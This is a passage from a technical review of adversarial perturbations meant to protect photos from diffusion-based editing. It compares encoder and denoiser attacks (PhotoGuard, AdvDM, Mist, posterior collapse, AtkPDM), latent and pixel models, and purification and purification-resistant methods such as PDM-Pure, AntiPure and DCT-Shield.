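On the 60 test edits, the encoder attack gave an SSIM of 0.58 and an FID of 131, between random noise (0.75 and 83) and the diffusion attack (0.50 and 168). By either score, the encoder attack's effect beyond that of random noise was more than half the diffusion attack's. Salman and colleagues also showed that the diffusion attack makes edits match their prompts less well, but they did not measure this for the encoder attack. They support their claim that edits still follow the prompt under the encoder attack only with example pictures.

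### Attacking the denoiser's prediction

AdvDM, the method of Liang and colleagues, avoids the long chain of denoising steps. It maximises the denoiser's training loss, which in a latent diffusion model is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{noise}}(x+\delta)=\mathbb{E}_{t,\varepsilon}\big\|\varepsilon_\theta(z_t,t)-\varepsilon\big\|_2^2,\qquad z_t=\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,\mathcal{E}(x+\delta)+\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\varepsilon$$

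Each gradient step therefore needs only one run of the denoiser, and the gradient passes back through that run and the encoder.

The attack took about 6 seconds per image with 40 gradient steps on a workstation graphics card. Liang and colleagues measured the damage mainly on textual inversion, using photos of aeroplanes. The FID between generated and training images was 54 without an attack, 123 after 10 steps, 186 after 40 and 212 after 1,000, so most of the increase came in the first 40 steps. A perturbation budget of 2/255 left the FID unchanged, and 4/255 doubled it. For image-to-image editing, they give only example pictures, in which the edits look unrealistic.

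Liang and Wu (2023), in *Mist*, combined the two aims. They maximise

$$w\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{noise}}(x+\delta)-\|\mathcal{E}(x+\delta)-\mathcal{E}(y)\|_2$$

so the perturbation should raise the denoiser's error and also move the latent toward that of a target picture $y$. The weight $w$ is 10,000 by default, and the target is a dense pattern made of the word "MIST". Liang and Wu found that the choice of target matters a great deal. In a DreamBooth test using only the latent term, the FID was 274 without an attack, 326 with a black target, 393 with the MIST pattern and 498 with a photo of a building.

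Combining the two terms worked better than using either alone with DreamBooth, but worse with textual inversion. With DreamBooth, the default mixture gave an FID of 445, compared with 393 for the latent term and 376 for the noise term. With textual inversion it gave 371, compared with 419 and 466. The scores also jumped up and down as $w$ grew. Some of this variation is probably chance, since each test used only 50 generated images.

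Xue and colleagues compared all three methods on edits. They perturbed 600 pictures (anime, portraits, landscapes and artworks) with a budget of 16/255 and 100 gradient steps, and edited them with SDEdit. For PhotoGuard they used the encoder attack with the MIST pattern as its target. The scores in this table are for their weakest edit setting. They apparently compare each edit with the original picture, since even the unprotected pictures score above zero:

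| Method | Memory | Time per image | FID | LPIPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No perturbation | – | – | 62 | 0.092 |
| AdvDM | 16 GB | 65 s | 252 | 0.511 |
| PhotoGuard, encoder attack | 8 GB | 30 s | 342 | 0.540 |
| Mist | 16 GB | 65 s | 347 | 0.543 |

Mist needs twice the memory and time of PhotoGuard's encoder attack but does almost the same damage, so the denoiser term adds almost nothing to the damage, at least at this weight.

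### Three pieces of evidence against the encoder

A photo can enter the model only through the encoder, so even AdvDM and the diffusion attack, which use the denoiser, change the latent. Their success therefore doesn't show that they mislead the denoiser. Xue and colleagues argue that the change in the latent causes nearly all the damage and that the denoiser is robust.

They first measured how much the latent changes. For each perturbed picture, they divided the largest change in any latent value by the largest change in any pixel value. The ratio reached about ten for AdvDM, PhotoGuard and Mist. They "normalized" both spaces before comparing them but don't give a formula, and the ratio depends heavily on how this is done.

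The same perturbation can give different ratios of latent shift to pixel shift, depending on how the latents and pixels are scaled. Stable Diffusion multiplies the raw output of its encoder by 0.18215 to bring the spread of the latent values to about 1. Suppose a perturbation moves a pixel value by 16/255, or 0.063 on a scale from 0 to 1, and moves a rescaled latent value by 0.63. The ratio is 10, or 5 if pixels run from −1 to 1. With raw latents, the latent shift is 3.4 and the ratio is 55 or 27, depending on the pixel scale.

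The gain also depends on the norm. The latent of a 512 by 512 pixel photo has 16,384 values, 48 times fewer than the photo. If every colour value moved by 0.063 and every latent value by 0.63, the gain would be 10 in the maximum norm but only $10/\sqrt{48}\approx1.4$ in the Euclidean norm. Most latent values presumably move less than the one that moves furthest, so the true Euclidean gain may be below 1.

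A comparison with random noise would avoid both problems. If a computed perturbation moved the latent ten times as far as random noise of the same strength, that factor would be the same on any scale. Xue and colleagues don't report this comparison, so their ratio shows that latents change a lot but not that the encoder is unusually fragile. A shift of 0.63 would still affect the denoiser, since it is more than half the usual spread of a latent value.

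Next, Xue and colleagues decoded the perturbed latents without any denoising. The decoded pictures already had the flaws of the finished edits. AdvDM left garish, contorted shapes, while PhotoGuard and Mist left the pattern of the target picture. This is more direct evidence than the ratio, because these flaws appeared without the denoiser.

How much the encoder's shift explains depends on the kind of edit, however. In the example pictures, SDEdit ran at strengths of 0.2 and 0.3, which keep most of the photo's latent. An edit that gentle resembles the decoded latent whether or not the denoiser is robust. *Exploring Adversarial Attacks against Latent Diffusion Model* (2024) reports that when AdvDM, restricted to very noisy steps, perturbed a photo of a cake, InstructPix2Pix turned the cake into a head with candles burning above it. A distorted texture does not easily explain a new object,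 so the denoiser probably contributed.

Finally, Xue and colleagues bypassed the encoder and ran PGD directly on the latent values, maximising the same training loss and allowing each value to move by up to 0.5 on their normalised scale. The denoiser still predicted the noise reasonably well. Edits stayed close to the attacked picture even at a far larger budget, which the paper gives as 256 (presumably 256/255). They suggest that the random noise in the denoiser's input protects it, since a perturbation has to work for many different draws of that noise. Their attack also failed on a pixel diffusion model, which has no encoder.

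A failed attack is weaker evidence than a successful one. Krishnamurthy Ramanaik and colleagues showed that autoencoders can look robust merely because the gradient shrinks before it reaches the input. The denoiser could have the same problem, since Xue and colleagues note that its Jacobian is badly conditioned at low noise levels. Their experiment shows that PGD on the training loss does not fool the denoiser, but another objective might do better.

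*Towards Robust Defense against Customization via Protective Perturbation Resistant to Diffusion-based Purification* repeated the direct attack in a small fine-tuning experiment. The attacked latents decoded to pictures in an unexpected style, but a model fine-tuned on them reproduced those pictures faithfully, so the perturbation had not disrupted the fine-tuning. The paper concludes that attacks are much weaker without gradients from the encoder.

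### Leaving out the denoiser's Jacobian

If the denoiser's reactions hardly matter, an attacker can skip the expensive part of AdvDM's gradient. Write $J_{\mathcal{E}}$ for the encoder's Jacobian, $J_\theta$ for the denoiser's, and $\lambda(t)$ for a weight that depends on the noise level. The chain rule gives

$$\nabla_x\mathcal{L}_{\text{noise}}=\mathbb{E}_{t,\varepsilon}\big[\lambda(t)\,J_{\mathcal{E}}^\top\,J_\theta^\top\,(\varepsilon_\theta(z_t,t)-\varepsilon)\big]$$

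Xue and colleagues replace $J_\theta$ with the identity matrix:

$$\nabla_x\mathcal{L}_{\text{noise}}\approx\mathbb{E}_{t,\varepsilon}\big[\lambda(t)\,J_{\mathcal{E}}^\top\,(\varepsilon_\theta(z_t,t)-\varepsilon)\big]$$

This shortcut comes from score distillation, a technique for creating 3D objects from text. The denoiser still runs forward to predict the noise, but the attacker backpropagates only through the encoder, using the prediction error as the direction in which to push the latent.

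The shortcut reduced AdvDM's memory use from 16 GB to 8 GB and its time per image from 65 seconds to 30. The FID fell slightly, from 252 to 243, and the LPIPS stayed at 0.511. During the attack, the training loss rose along nearly the same curve with the shortcut as without it.

This supports the view that the encoder is the weak point, but less strongly than it seems to. When $z_t$ is almost pure noise, the correct prediction is almost $z_t$ itself, so the denoiser's Jacobian is close to the identity. The shortcut therefore discards little information at those steps, whatever the denoiser's weaknesses. At low noise levels the shortcut is much less accurate, so the good results there suggest that the attack was not exploiting the finer details of how the denoiser responds to its input.

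### Why lowering the loss also works

Xue and colleagues' finding that minimising AdvDM's loss blurs edits is surprising, because a lower loss means that the denoiser predicts the noise better. They explain it with the score distillation form of the gradient, which is also the gradient of a weighted KL divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. Here the divergence is between the distribution of noisy versions of the photo's latent and the model's distribution of noisy latents, so minimising it moves the photo toward images that are likely under the model. In an idealised case where the model has memorised its training images, the photo moves toward a blurry blend of them. A real model has not memorised its training images in this way, so this suggests a cause but does not prove it. Fine detail may also be hard to tell from noise, which would make removing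 it the easiest way to reduce the denoiser's error.

Whether blurring is the better attack depends on the measure. Without the shortcut, minimising the loss gave an FID of 199, below AdvDM's 252, but raised the LPIPS from 0.511 to 0.604. With the shortcut, the scores were 206 and 0.535. Xue and colleagues also asked 53 people to rank the methods by how well they had spoiled the edits, with 5 points for first place. The minimised version with the shortcut averaged 4.34, PhotoGuard 3.23 and AdvDM 2.03. PhotoGuard also beats AdvDM on FID, but the minimised version comes last. People also found the minimised version's perturbations the most natural, because they tend to follow edges already in the picture.

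### A study that points to the denoiser

*On the Robustness of Latent Diffusion Models* (2023) reached what looks like the opposite conclusion. It attacked eight modules of Stable Diffusion 1.5 one at a time. For each module $m$, it searched for the pixel perturbation that most changes that module's output $f^m$ under a given prompt $p$:

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\ \|f^m(x+\delta,p)-f^m(x,p)\|_2$$

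The budget was 0.1, about 25 levels out of 255 if pixels ran from 0 to 1, and each attack took 15 gradient steps. The test set had 500 pairs of images and prompts. The CLIP score measures how well an edit matches its prompt, so a lower score means a more successful attack. The SSIM compares the edit with the edit of the clean photo. The modules in this table come from the encoder, the decoder and the U-Net, the network that serves as the denoiser in early Stable Diffusion versions:

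| Target of the attack | CLIP score | SSIM |
|---|---|---|
| No perturbation | 34.74 | 1.000 |
| Random noise | 34.18 | 0.198 |
| Encoder | 33.82 | 0.226 |
| Decoder | 34.14 | 0.223 |
| U-Net: cross-attention | 34.48 | 0.250 |
| U-Net: self-attention | 32.37 | 0.108 |
| U-Net: feed-forward layers | 31.72 | 0.096 |
| U-Net: ResNet blocks | 29.89 | 0.076 |

The ResNet blocks, which are the U-Net's convolutional layers, were by far the most vulnerable. The encoder attack was barely more effective than random noise, and by SSIM it was less effective.

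The two studies mostly measure different things. *On the Robustness of Latent Diffusion Models* ranks the objectives an attacker could optimise, while Xue and colleagues examine where the disturbance grows on its way through the model. The first study always perturbs the pixels, so even a perturbation aimed at the ResNet blocks reaches them through the encoder, as a change in the latent. It can therefore both be true that the encoder lets large disturbances through and that an attacker finds the most harmful one by optimising an objective deep in the U-Net.

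The settings also differ. *On the Robustness of Latent Diffusion Models* edited at a strength of 0.7, which adds a lot of noise to the photo's latent. An attack that includes the denoiser can be optimized for changes that survive this noise, while an encoder attack doesn't account for it. The paper's encoder attack was also weak, with 15 steps and no target picture. PhotoGuard takes 200 steps toward a chosen target, and Liang and Wu found that the choice of target matters considerably.

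Studies still disagree about whether computing a gradient through the denoiser is worthwhile for an attacker. Xue and colleagues found that it added nothing to AdvDM, while *On the Robustness of Latent Diffusion Models* found it very useful for attacks on internal features. Decoding the latents from the ResNet attack without denoising would help settle this. If the decoded pictures were already ruined, the encoder's shift would explain this attack too. If they looked normal, a small but well-chosen shift must have caused the denoiser to fail.

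The ranking of modules as attack targets also varies between models. For inpainting with Stable Diffusion 1.5, the encoder attack lowered the CLIP score most (to 33.04, against 33.44 for the ResNet attack), but the ResNet attack changed the edits more as measured by SSIM. On InstructPix2Pix, the U-Net attack lowered the CLIP score more than the encoder attack (31.65 against 33.94), but the encoder attack produced a lower SSIM (0.125 against 0.153). On Stable Diffusion 2.1, an attack on the decoding stage lowered the CLIP score slightly more than either. The ResNet attack's lead is also fragile, because simply resizing and padding the photo before editing raised the CLIP score after that attack from 29.89 to 33.84.

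*Targeted Attack Improves Protection against Unauthorized Diffusion Customization* (2023), which introduced the ACE method, holds instead that all these attacks work by biasing the denoiser's prediction. This need not contradict Xue and colleagues. Even a perfect denoiser will predict something different when given a different latent, so the fault behind a biased prediction could lie in the denoiser or before it.

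### Emptying the latent

The case against the encoder suggests a cheap attack that ignores the denoiser altogether. Guo, Lei and colleagues (2024), in *A Grey-box Attack against Latent Diffusion Model-based Image Editing by Posterior Collapse*, built one on a familiar failure in the training of VAEs. In posterior collapse, the encoder outputs the same uninformative distribution for every picture. Guo and colleagues provoke this in a finished encoder through a perturbation of the photo. With $\mu_i$ and $\sigma_i^2$ for the encoder's means and variances, the attack minimises the KL divergence from a bell curve with mean 0 and variance $v$:

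$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{KL}}=\frac{1}{2}\sum_i\left(\frac{\mu_i^2+\sigma_i^2}{v}-1+\ln\frac{v}{\sigma_i^2}\right)$$

They set $v$ to $10^{-8}$, which makes $\mu_i^2/v$ much larger than the other terms. The gradient's overall scale has no effect because PGD uses only the sign. In effect, the attack shrinks all the means toward zero, so it is nearly the same as PhotoGuard's encoder attack with an all-zero latent as the target, although it was derived differently.

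The attack needs only the encoder, which holds 3.39% of the model's parameters. Guo and colleagues tested it on 1,000 photos with five kinds of prompt, using a perturbation budget of 16/255 and 40 gradient steps. For every prompt, it gave a higher LPIPS and a lower PSNR against the clean edit than AdvDM, PhotoGuard, Mist and the shortcut by Xue and colleagues. With an empty prompt on Stable Diffusion 1.5, for instance, its LPIPS was 0.617, compared with 0.563 for PhotoGuard.

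The FID results were less favourable, with the new attack scoring highest only for "add some snow". When the prompt was a caption of the photo, its FID was 69, compared with 99 for the shortcut. This is probably because a nearly empty latent contains little information about the photo, so the model relies on the prompt. With a good caption, it can then produce plausible pictures of the right kind of thing, which differ from the clean edits in every detail but resemble them as a set. That may be good enough for someone who wants to keep a particular photo from being reused, but not for someone who wants visibly broken edits.

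Guo and colleagues also tried the reverse, maximising the loss with $v=1$ to push the latent values outward. The edited images stayed close to the original photo but had watermark-like flaws, and in one example the requested snow never appeared. Pushing the values outward can therefore block the edit, whereas emptying the latent loses the photo.

### What held up on later models

Most of this evidence comes from Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 1.5 and models built on them. Later work on these models supports the focus on the encoder. Bala, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025), in *DCT-Shield*, found that minimising the length of the latent directly worked better than moving it toward a target, and that attacking the full diffusion process brought no significant improvement over attacking the encoder alone. They tested InstructPix2Pix and inpainting with Stable Diffusion 1.5. Their method perturbs the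 rounded frequency coefficients that JPEG compression stores, rather than pixels, so that the perturbation can survive compression.

*CAT* (2025) attributes the effect of protective perturbations to distorted latents. To make protected pictures editable, it proposes retraining only the autoencoder until it reconstructs them correctly. *Enhancing Variational Autoencoders with Smooth Robust Latent Encoding* (2025) trained Stable Diffusion's autoencoder on perturbed images in general, which made the encoder more robust and made it respond more smoothly to changes in its input. The weakness therefore depends at least partly on how developers train the encoder, and they could reduce it in future models.

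Transfer to other models is less certain. Xue and colleagues found that perturbations computed on Stable Diffusion 1.4 also worked on versions 1.5 and 2.1. Guo and colleagues computed theirs on version 1.5 and report that, of five methods, theirs transferred best to Stable Diffusion 2.0 and to SDXL, a larger successor. But their chart rescales every measure so that the best method scores 1, so it shows how the methods rank but not how much damage they do. They also note that version 2.0 uses a fine-tuned copy of version 1.5's encoder, so an attack on one should largely work on the other.

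*Universal Image Immunization against Diffusion-based Image Editing via Semantic Injection* (2026) tested perturbations made with Stable Diffusion 1.5 on Stable Diffusion 3, which uses a transformer as its denoiser instead of a U-Net. All the methods tended to do worse on the newer model. The paper presents this as a difference between denoiser architectures, but Stable Diffusion 3 also has a new encoder with four times as many latent channels. If the encoder is the weak point, the new encoder alone could explain the drop.

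Salman and colleagues had expected their perturbations to fail on future models, so they proposed a remedy that depends on the developers. A company would offer a service that immunizes photos against its current model. When it trained the next model, it would plant the same perturbations as a backdoor, a hidden trigger that makes the new model fail on those photos too.

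## Latent and pixel diffusion models under the same attack

If the encoder causes most of the damage, pixel diffusion models should be hard to attack, because they have none. Xue and Chen (2024), in *Rethinking Adversarial Attacks as Protection Against Diffusion-based Mimicry*, tested this by running the same attacks on both kinds of model. (Both had also worked on the shortcut that leaves out the denoiser's Jacobian.)

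Their latent models were Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 1.5 and DiT-XL/2, which has a transformer as its denoiser. Their pixel models were Guided Diffusion and the first two stages of DeepFloyd IF, a text-to-image system that generates a picture of 64 by 64 pixels and enlarges it in later stages. DiT-XL/2 and Guided Diffusion had learned from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photos, so Xue and Chen perturbed ImageNet photos for them. For the other models, which had learned from captioned pictures on the web, they used 400 anime pictures, portraits, landscapes and artworks. PGD attacked the denoiser's prediction under budgets of 4/255, 8/255 and 16/255. SDEdit then edited the perturbed pictures, and the FID compared the edits with real pictures of the same kind. At 8/255 the results were:

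| Model | What it denoises | FID, clean input | FID, perturbed input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | latents | 45 | 179 |
| Guided Diffusion | pixels | 109 | 110 |
| DeepFloyd IF, first stage | pixels | 186 | 188 |

The perturbation quadrupled Stable Diffusion's FID but hardly changed that of the other two models. DiT-XL/2 was also easy to attack, while the pixel models' edits stayed intact even with perturbations as large as 16/255. PhotoGuard's diffusion attack, which optimises through the whole editor, also failed on the pixel models, as did a targeted attack that pulls the denoiser's prediction toward a chosen picture. Xue and Chen report that attacks adapted to pixel models fail as well.

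### Why a denoiser might absorb a perturbation

Their explanation is that a denoiser is trained to remove Gaussian noise and return a realistic image, so when it receives a faint added pattern under much stronger noise, it removes both.

At the step where photo and noise have equal weight ($\bar\alpha_t=0.5$), a change of 8/255 is 0.063 on a pixel scale from −1 to 1, while the noise has a standard deviation of 1, about 16 times as much. If a latent model's encoder enlarged the change tenfold on these scales, the noise would be only 1.6 times as strong as the change.

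But noise alone can't keep a network from detecting the pattern if the network adds up many pixels with signs matching the pattern's, as the toy encoder did. Over the 196,608 colour values of a 256 by 256 picture, the perturbation would contribute about 12,300 to the sum and the noise typically only about 440. The robustness must therefore come from what the denoiser has learned. Gaussian noise has a component in every direction, so a strong reaction to any one pattern would reduce the network's accuracy throughout training. This plausibly explains why the denoiser reacts weakly, but it doesn't rule out an attack.

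*Towards Robust Defense against Customization via Protective Perturbation Resistant to Diffusion-based Purification* examined the activations inside a pixel denoiser under attack. The perturbation barely changed the activations in the first half of the U-Net or in its middle block. Clear differences appeared partway through the second half, then shrank before the output. The paper suggests that the U-Net's skip connections, which carry activations from early layers directly to late ones, weaken the disturbance.

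### What the comparison leaves uncontrolled

No two models in the comparison differ only in whether they have an encoder, because architecture, training data and resolution also vary. But neither architecture nor training data can explain the gap on its own. Stable Diffusion and Guided Diffusion both use a U-Net, DiT-XL/2 and Guided Diffusion were both trained on ImageNet, and Stable Diffusion and DeepFloyd IF were both trained on captioned web images. In each pair, only the latent model was easy to attack.

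Resolution matters more for DeepFloyd IF. Its first stage takes 12,288 colour values, compared with 786,432 for a photo of 512 by 512 pixels. If the advantage of a coordinated perturbation grows with the square root of the number of values, as in the toy encoder, it is an eighth as large for this stage. The stage would therefore be hard to attack even if pixel denoisers were fragile. Guided Diffusion, at 256 by 256, gives better evidence about pixel denoisers, since Xue and Chen found Stable Diffusion easy to attack at that size too.

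Xue and Chen's test of DeepFloyd IF's second stage was easy on the model. That stage enlarges a 64 by 64 copy of the photo. They perturbed only the larger photo, so the model could recover the main features from the clean small copy. Someone editing the photo in practice would make the small copy from the perturbed version.

The two models' clean scores also differ a great deal. DeepFloyd IF's edits of clean pictures have a worse FID (186) than Stable Diffusion's edits of perturbed ones (179). The rise in each model's FID indicates the attack's effect on that model, but the table doesn't show that pixel models make better edits.

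It is harder to judge how strong the attacks were. All of them targeted the denoiser's prediction or the finished edit, and Krishnamurthy Ramanaik and colleagues had shown that attacking an autoencoder's internal layers can succeed where attacking its output fails. Attacking the internal layers of a pixel denoiser might work too.

### An attack on the denoiser's internal features

Shih, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Pixel Is Not a Barrier*, built one. Their attack, AtkPDM, adds noise to the clean photo and to the perturbed one, runs both through the denoiser, and compares the activations in the U-Net's middle block. This is the block that loss-based attacks had left almost untouched. AtkPDM treats each set of activations as a Gaussian distribution with mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$ and increases the 2-Wasserstein distance between the two, a measure of how far one distribution would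 have to move to become the other:

$$W_2^2=\|\mu-\mu'\|_2^2+\mathrm{tr}\Big(\Sigma+\Sigma'-2\big(\Sigma'^{1/2}\,\Sigma\,\Sigma'^{1/2}\big)^{1/2}\Big)$$

The primed symbols belong to the perturbed photo. As with AdvDM, each gradient step needs only a single noise level.

AtkPDM limits how much the perturbation changes the features that VGG16, a pretrained image classifier, extracts from the photo, but sets no limit on changes to individual pixels. Whenever an attack step exceeds the feature limit, further steps reduce that change. A variant, AtkPDM+, encodes the photo with Stable Diffusion's autoencoder, changes the latent and decodes the result, which makes the changes look more natural. The attack uses the autoencoder only to craft the perturbation, and the model under attack doesn't have one.

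Shih and colleagues tested three pixel models that generate 256 by 256 pictures of churches, cats or faces, with 30 pictures for each. Half of the pictures came from the models' own training sets. SDEdit started at noise step 500 of 1,000. In each cell of this table, the first number is the LPIPS between the original photo and the perturbed one, which should be low, and the second is the LPIPS between their edits, which should be high:

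| Method | Churches | Cats | Faces |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdvDM | 0.73 / 0.17 | 0.65 / 0.10 | 0.64 / 0.02 |
| Minimised loss with the shortcut | 0.67 / 0.23 | 0.80 / 0.18 | 0.91 / 0.08 |
| AtkPDM | 0.26 / 0.40 | 0.29 / 0.39 | 0.36 / 0.40 |
| AtkPDM+ | 0.13 / 0.33 | 0.09 / 0.18 | 0.12 / 0.24 |

The first two rows strongly support Xue and Chen. AdvDM made the face photos look very different, yet edits of the attacked photos were almost the same as edits of the clean ones. AtkPDM changed the photos less but changed their edits more.

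The internal features seem to have made the difference. When Shih and colleagues attacked the training loss with the same autoencoder and the same kind of limit, church photos changed by 0.13 and their edits by 0.08. With the feature loss, the photos also changed by 0.13, but the edits changed by 0.33.

It is less clear how visible the perturbations are. The SSIM between the original and perturbed photos was only 0.56 to 0.75 for AtkPDM, and 0.81 to 0.83 for AtkPDM+. The PSNR values in these tables help little, because edits with an SSIM as low as 0.14 still score about 28 decibels, which is very close to the floor that an overflow in 8-bit arithmetic would produce.

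The damage is also smaller on pixel models than on latent models. AtkPDM changed the edits of latent models by an LPIPS of 0.72 to 0.78 and those of pixel models by about 0.40, although the settings of the two tests differed somewhat. On DeepFloyd IF, the only large text-guided pixel model in the study, AtkPDM+ changed the edits by 0.10. The minimised-loss attack changed them by 0.36, but it also changed the input photos by 0.46.

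AtkPDM+ perturbations computed on the church model also worked on a model trained on bedrooms, where the LPIPS of the edits fell only from 0.33 to 0.29, though this tests just one pair of similar models. Shih and colleagues also report that common countermeasures didn't help. LPIPS was 0.36 after JPEG compression, 0.35 after purification with Stable Diffusion and 0.42 after cropping and resizing, so all three seemed to make the attack slightly stronger. But cropping a photo changes its edit whether or not the photo is perturbed, which could explain that increase. Purification with Stable Diffusion is an easy test for AtkPDM+, because the perturbation comes out of Stable Diffusion's own autoencoder and should pass through it again with little loss. Shih and colleagues didn't try purification with a pixel model.

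Shih and colleagues conclude that pixel models resist small changes to pixel values but are vulnerable to "perceptual-level" ones, a narrower position than their title suggests. Most of Xue and Chen's finding still holds, since both studies observed that a perturbation within an ordinary pixel budget that ruins an edit in Stable Diffusion does almost nothing to a pixel model. The broader claim that diffusion denoisers are robust does not hold for the small pixel models that Shih and colleagues attacked, but the evidence still favours it for large ones.

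### Using a pixel model to remove perturbations

A model that ignores a perturbation while editing can also clean the photo before another model edits it. The procedure is SDEdit with little noise, starting from a low step $t_p$:

$$x_{\text{pure}}=\mathrm{Denoise}\big(\sqrt{\bar\alpha_{t_p}}\,(x+\delta)+\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_{t_p}}\,\varepsilon,\ \ t_p\to 0\big)$$

More noise removes more of the perturbation, but also more of the photo's real detail. The purifier works without information about how the perturbation was made, and the user can then pass the cleaned photo to any editor.

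Zhao, Duan and colleagues extended this to large photos with GrIDPure, in *Can Protective Perturbation Safeguard Personal Data from Being Exploited by Stable Diffusion?* (2024). GrIDPure cuts the photo into overlapping 256-by-256-pixel squares, purifies each with a small amount of noise, averages the overlaps and repeats the process. Several rounds with little noise preserve the photo's structure better than one round with a lot of noise.

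Xue and Chen used the much larger DeepFloyd IF for their own purifier, PDM-Pure. It works in four steps:

1. Shrink the perturbed photo to two copies, one of 64 by 64 pixels and one of 256 by 256.
2. Add noise to the larger copy and denoise it with the second stage of DeepFloyd IF, which also receives the small copy and a general prompt.
3. Enlarge the result to 1,024 by 1,024 pixels with the third stage.
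4. Shrink it to the original size.

They applied PDM-Pure to 512 by 512 images that AdvDM, PhotoGuard, Mist, Glaze and other methods had perturbed, with budgets of up to 16/255. PDM-Pure largely restored the FID of later SDEdit edits for every method they scored, and outperformed JPEG compression, cropping and resizing, a filter for high-frequency noise, and GrIDPure. GrIDPure had trouble with strong, colourful perturbations and left visible lines between its squares. Inpainting, textual inversion and lightweight fine-tuning with LoRA also worked again on the purified images.

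Purification failed when it used Stable Diffusion instead. The perturbations transfer between latent models, so they disrupt the purifier in the same way as the editor. Both purifiers add a little noise and then denoise, so their different results are further evidence for the role of the encoder.

The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the pixel denoiser, though, because PDM-Pure also shrinks the photo before adding noise. If the small copy is an average over blocks of 8 by 8 pixels, a pattern with random signs loses seven eighths of its strength, while the subject of the photo stays recognisable. A version of Stable Diffusion that received the same shrunken copy might purify better than the version that failed. Whatever the cause, the result is bad for immunization in practice, because DeepFloyd IF is openly available and the person who wants to edit the photo can run the purifier.

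Purification looks less effective in research on classifiers, where a defender purifies each input before classifying it. *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024) argues that much of the protection comes from randomness rather than from removing the perturbation, because randomness keeps an attacker from finding the most effective direction. In *How Do Diffusion Models Improve* (2025), the robustness gained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photos, fell to about 24% when the random numbers stayed fixed, while earlier reports had approached 70%. *DiffBreak* found that the defence collapses against attackers who compute correct gradients and can resubmit an input until one random purification fails.

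Only part of this applies to photo editing, because the roles are reversed. Repeated attempts help the person purifying the photo, who can run the purifier many times and keep the best result. The person who immunizes the photo posts it once and cannot control the noise that the purifier will add. The finding about correct gradients does apply, since it suggests that a perturbation designed to counter the purifier could work better than one designed without considering it.

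### Perturbations built to survive purification

*Towards Robust Defense against Customization via Protective Perturbation Resistant to Diffusion-based Purification* follows this approach with a method called AntiPure. It considers two opposite goals. One is a perturbation that purification leaves in place, so that it can still harm the model that comes afterwards. The other is a perturbation that makes the purifier itself damage the photo:

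$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\ \|\mathrm{Pure}(x+\delta)-(x+\delta)\|_\infty$$

The paper chooses the second goal. Purifying the same photo with different noise gives results that differ from one another by far more than the perturbation, so a precise pattern is unlikely to reach the next model.

The purifier is still a difficult target. It has no encoder to attack, and its weights are frozen, so a perturbed photo can't corrupt them as it can in fine-tuning. It also starts from a low noise level, where the picture's outlines are already set, so an attack can only change texture.

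AntiPure adds two terms to the usual attack on the denoiser's training loss. One works on the clean picture that the denoiser predicts, which follows from the noisy picture $x_t$ and the predicted noise:

$$\hat x_0=\frac{x_t-\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\varepsilon_\theta(x_t,t)}{\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}}$$

It divides $\hat x_0$ into small patches and alters the high frequencies in each, where the purifier has the least control. The other term makes the denoiser's outputs at different steps more alike. A denoiser uses the step number to determine how much noise to remove, and this term weakens its response to that number.

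AntiPure was tested on two sets of face photos, which were purified before being used to fine-tune Stable Diffusion with DreamBooth or LoRA. Of the perturbations compared, AntiPure's were the least visible and distorted the final images most. According to a summary of the experiments, its effect grew with the number of purification rounds, while that of other methods did not. This fits the design, since each round gives the purifier another chance to add faulty texture.

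The paper describes AntiPure as a diagnostic tool and distorting the picture's structure as infeasible. Its stated aims are to make misuse harder and the resulting pictures easier to recognise as fake. Someone who wants to keep their face out of an edited photo would gain little from strange texture on a face that is still recognisable. The experiments concern fine-tuning, so they don't show how much of the damage would remain after a single edit, when the editor's own denoiser might smooth the texture away.

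### Perturbations built to survive JPEG

JPEG compression is a much simpler threat than a purifier, and it is common because websites often compress uploads. A JPEG encoder separates brightness from colour, divides the image into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels, and expresses each block as a sum of 64 wave patterns. It then divides the strength of each pattern by a step size and rounds the result to a whole number, so larger steps give smaller files.

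Rounding can erase a perturbation. Suppose a pattern has strength 37 and the step is 10. Dividing 37 by 10 gives 3.7, which the file stores as 4. If a perturbation raises the strength to 42, the result is 4.2, which the file also stores as 4.

DCT-Shield, the method of Bala and colleagues, changes the stored numbers directly. In the example, it could change the 4 to a 5, which decodes to a strength of 50 and survives another compression with the same steps. The method runs PGD for 1,000 iterations to shrink the latent that Stable Diffusion's encoder produces from the decoded picture, changing each number by at most 1 in either direction. Adding the perturbation after the rounding also avoids having to differentiate through the rounding function, whose gradient is zero almost everywhere.

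DCT-Shield's perturbation has half as many adjustable numbers as one in pixels, because JPEG stores colour at reduced resolution. It has no fixed pixel budget, so Bala and colleagues compare its visibility with that of other methods' perturbations at a budget of 16/255, using 150 photos for instruction-based editing and 56 for inpainting. They report that DCT-Shield is usually less visible, protects about as well and survives JPEG compression over a much wider range of quality settings.

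Whether the perturbation survives still depends on how coarse the later compression is. By default, DCT-Shield uses the steps for JPEG quality 95. Xue and Chen ran their JPEG test at quality 65, where the steps are seven times as large under the usual JPEG scaling. With a step of 70 in the example, 40 and 50 both round to 1 and the perturbation is lost, though some changes would still cross a rounding boundary. A user can choose a lower quality in advance, but this makes the changes to the image larger and more visible. Another variant changes only the brightness, which JPEG preserves better than colour.

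Neither defence solves the other's problem. DCT-Shield depends on distorting an encoder's output, so there is no particular reason to expect it to survive a pixel model that regenerates the photo's fine detail. AntiPure puts its effect into high frequencies, which JPEG stores least precisely.

### Hardening the encoder, or removing it

Anyone who has the model's weights and wants to edit immunized photos can retrain the autoencoder to make its encoder more robust, as in *Enhancing Variational Autoencoders with Smooth Robust Latent Encoding* and *CAT*, without the original developer's help.

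A hardened encoder would also allow a fairer version of Xue and Chen's comparison. Researchers could run the same attack on Stable Diffusion with the original encoder and with the hardened one, keeping the denoiser, resolution and training data the same. If the damage disappeared, the encoder must have caused it, but if it remained after a fresh attack on the hardened model, the denoiser would be contributing too. The hardened encoder would have to produce nearly the same latents as the original for clean photos, because the denoiser was trained on the original's latents.

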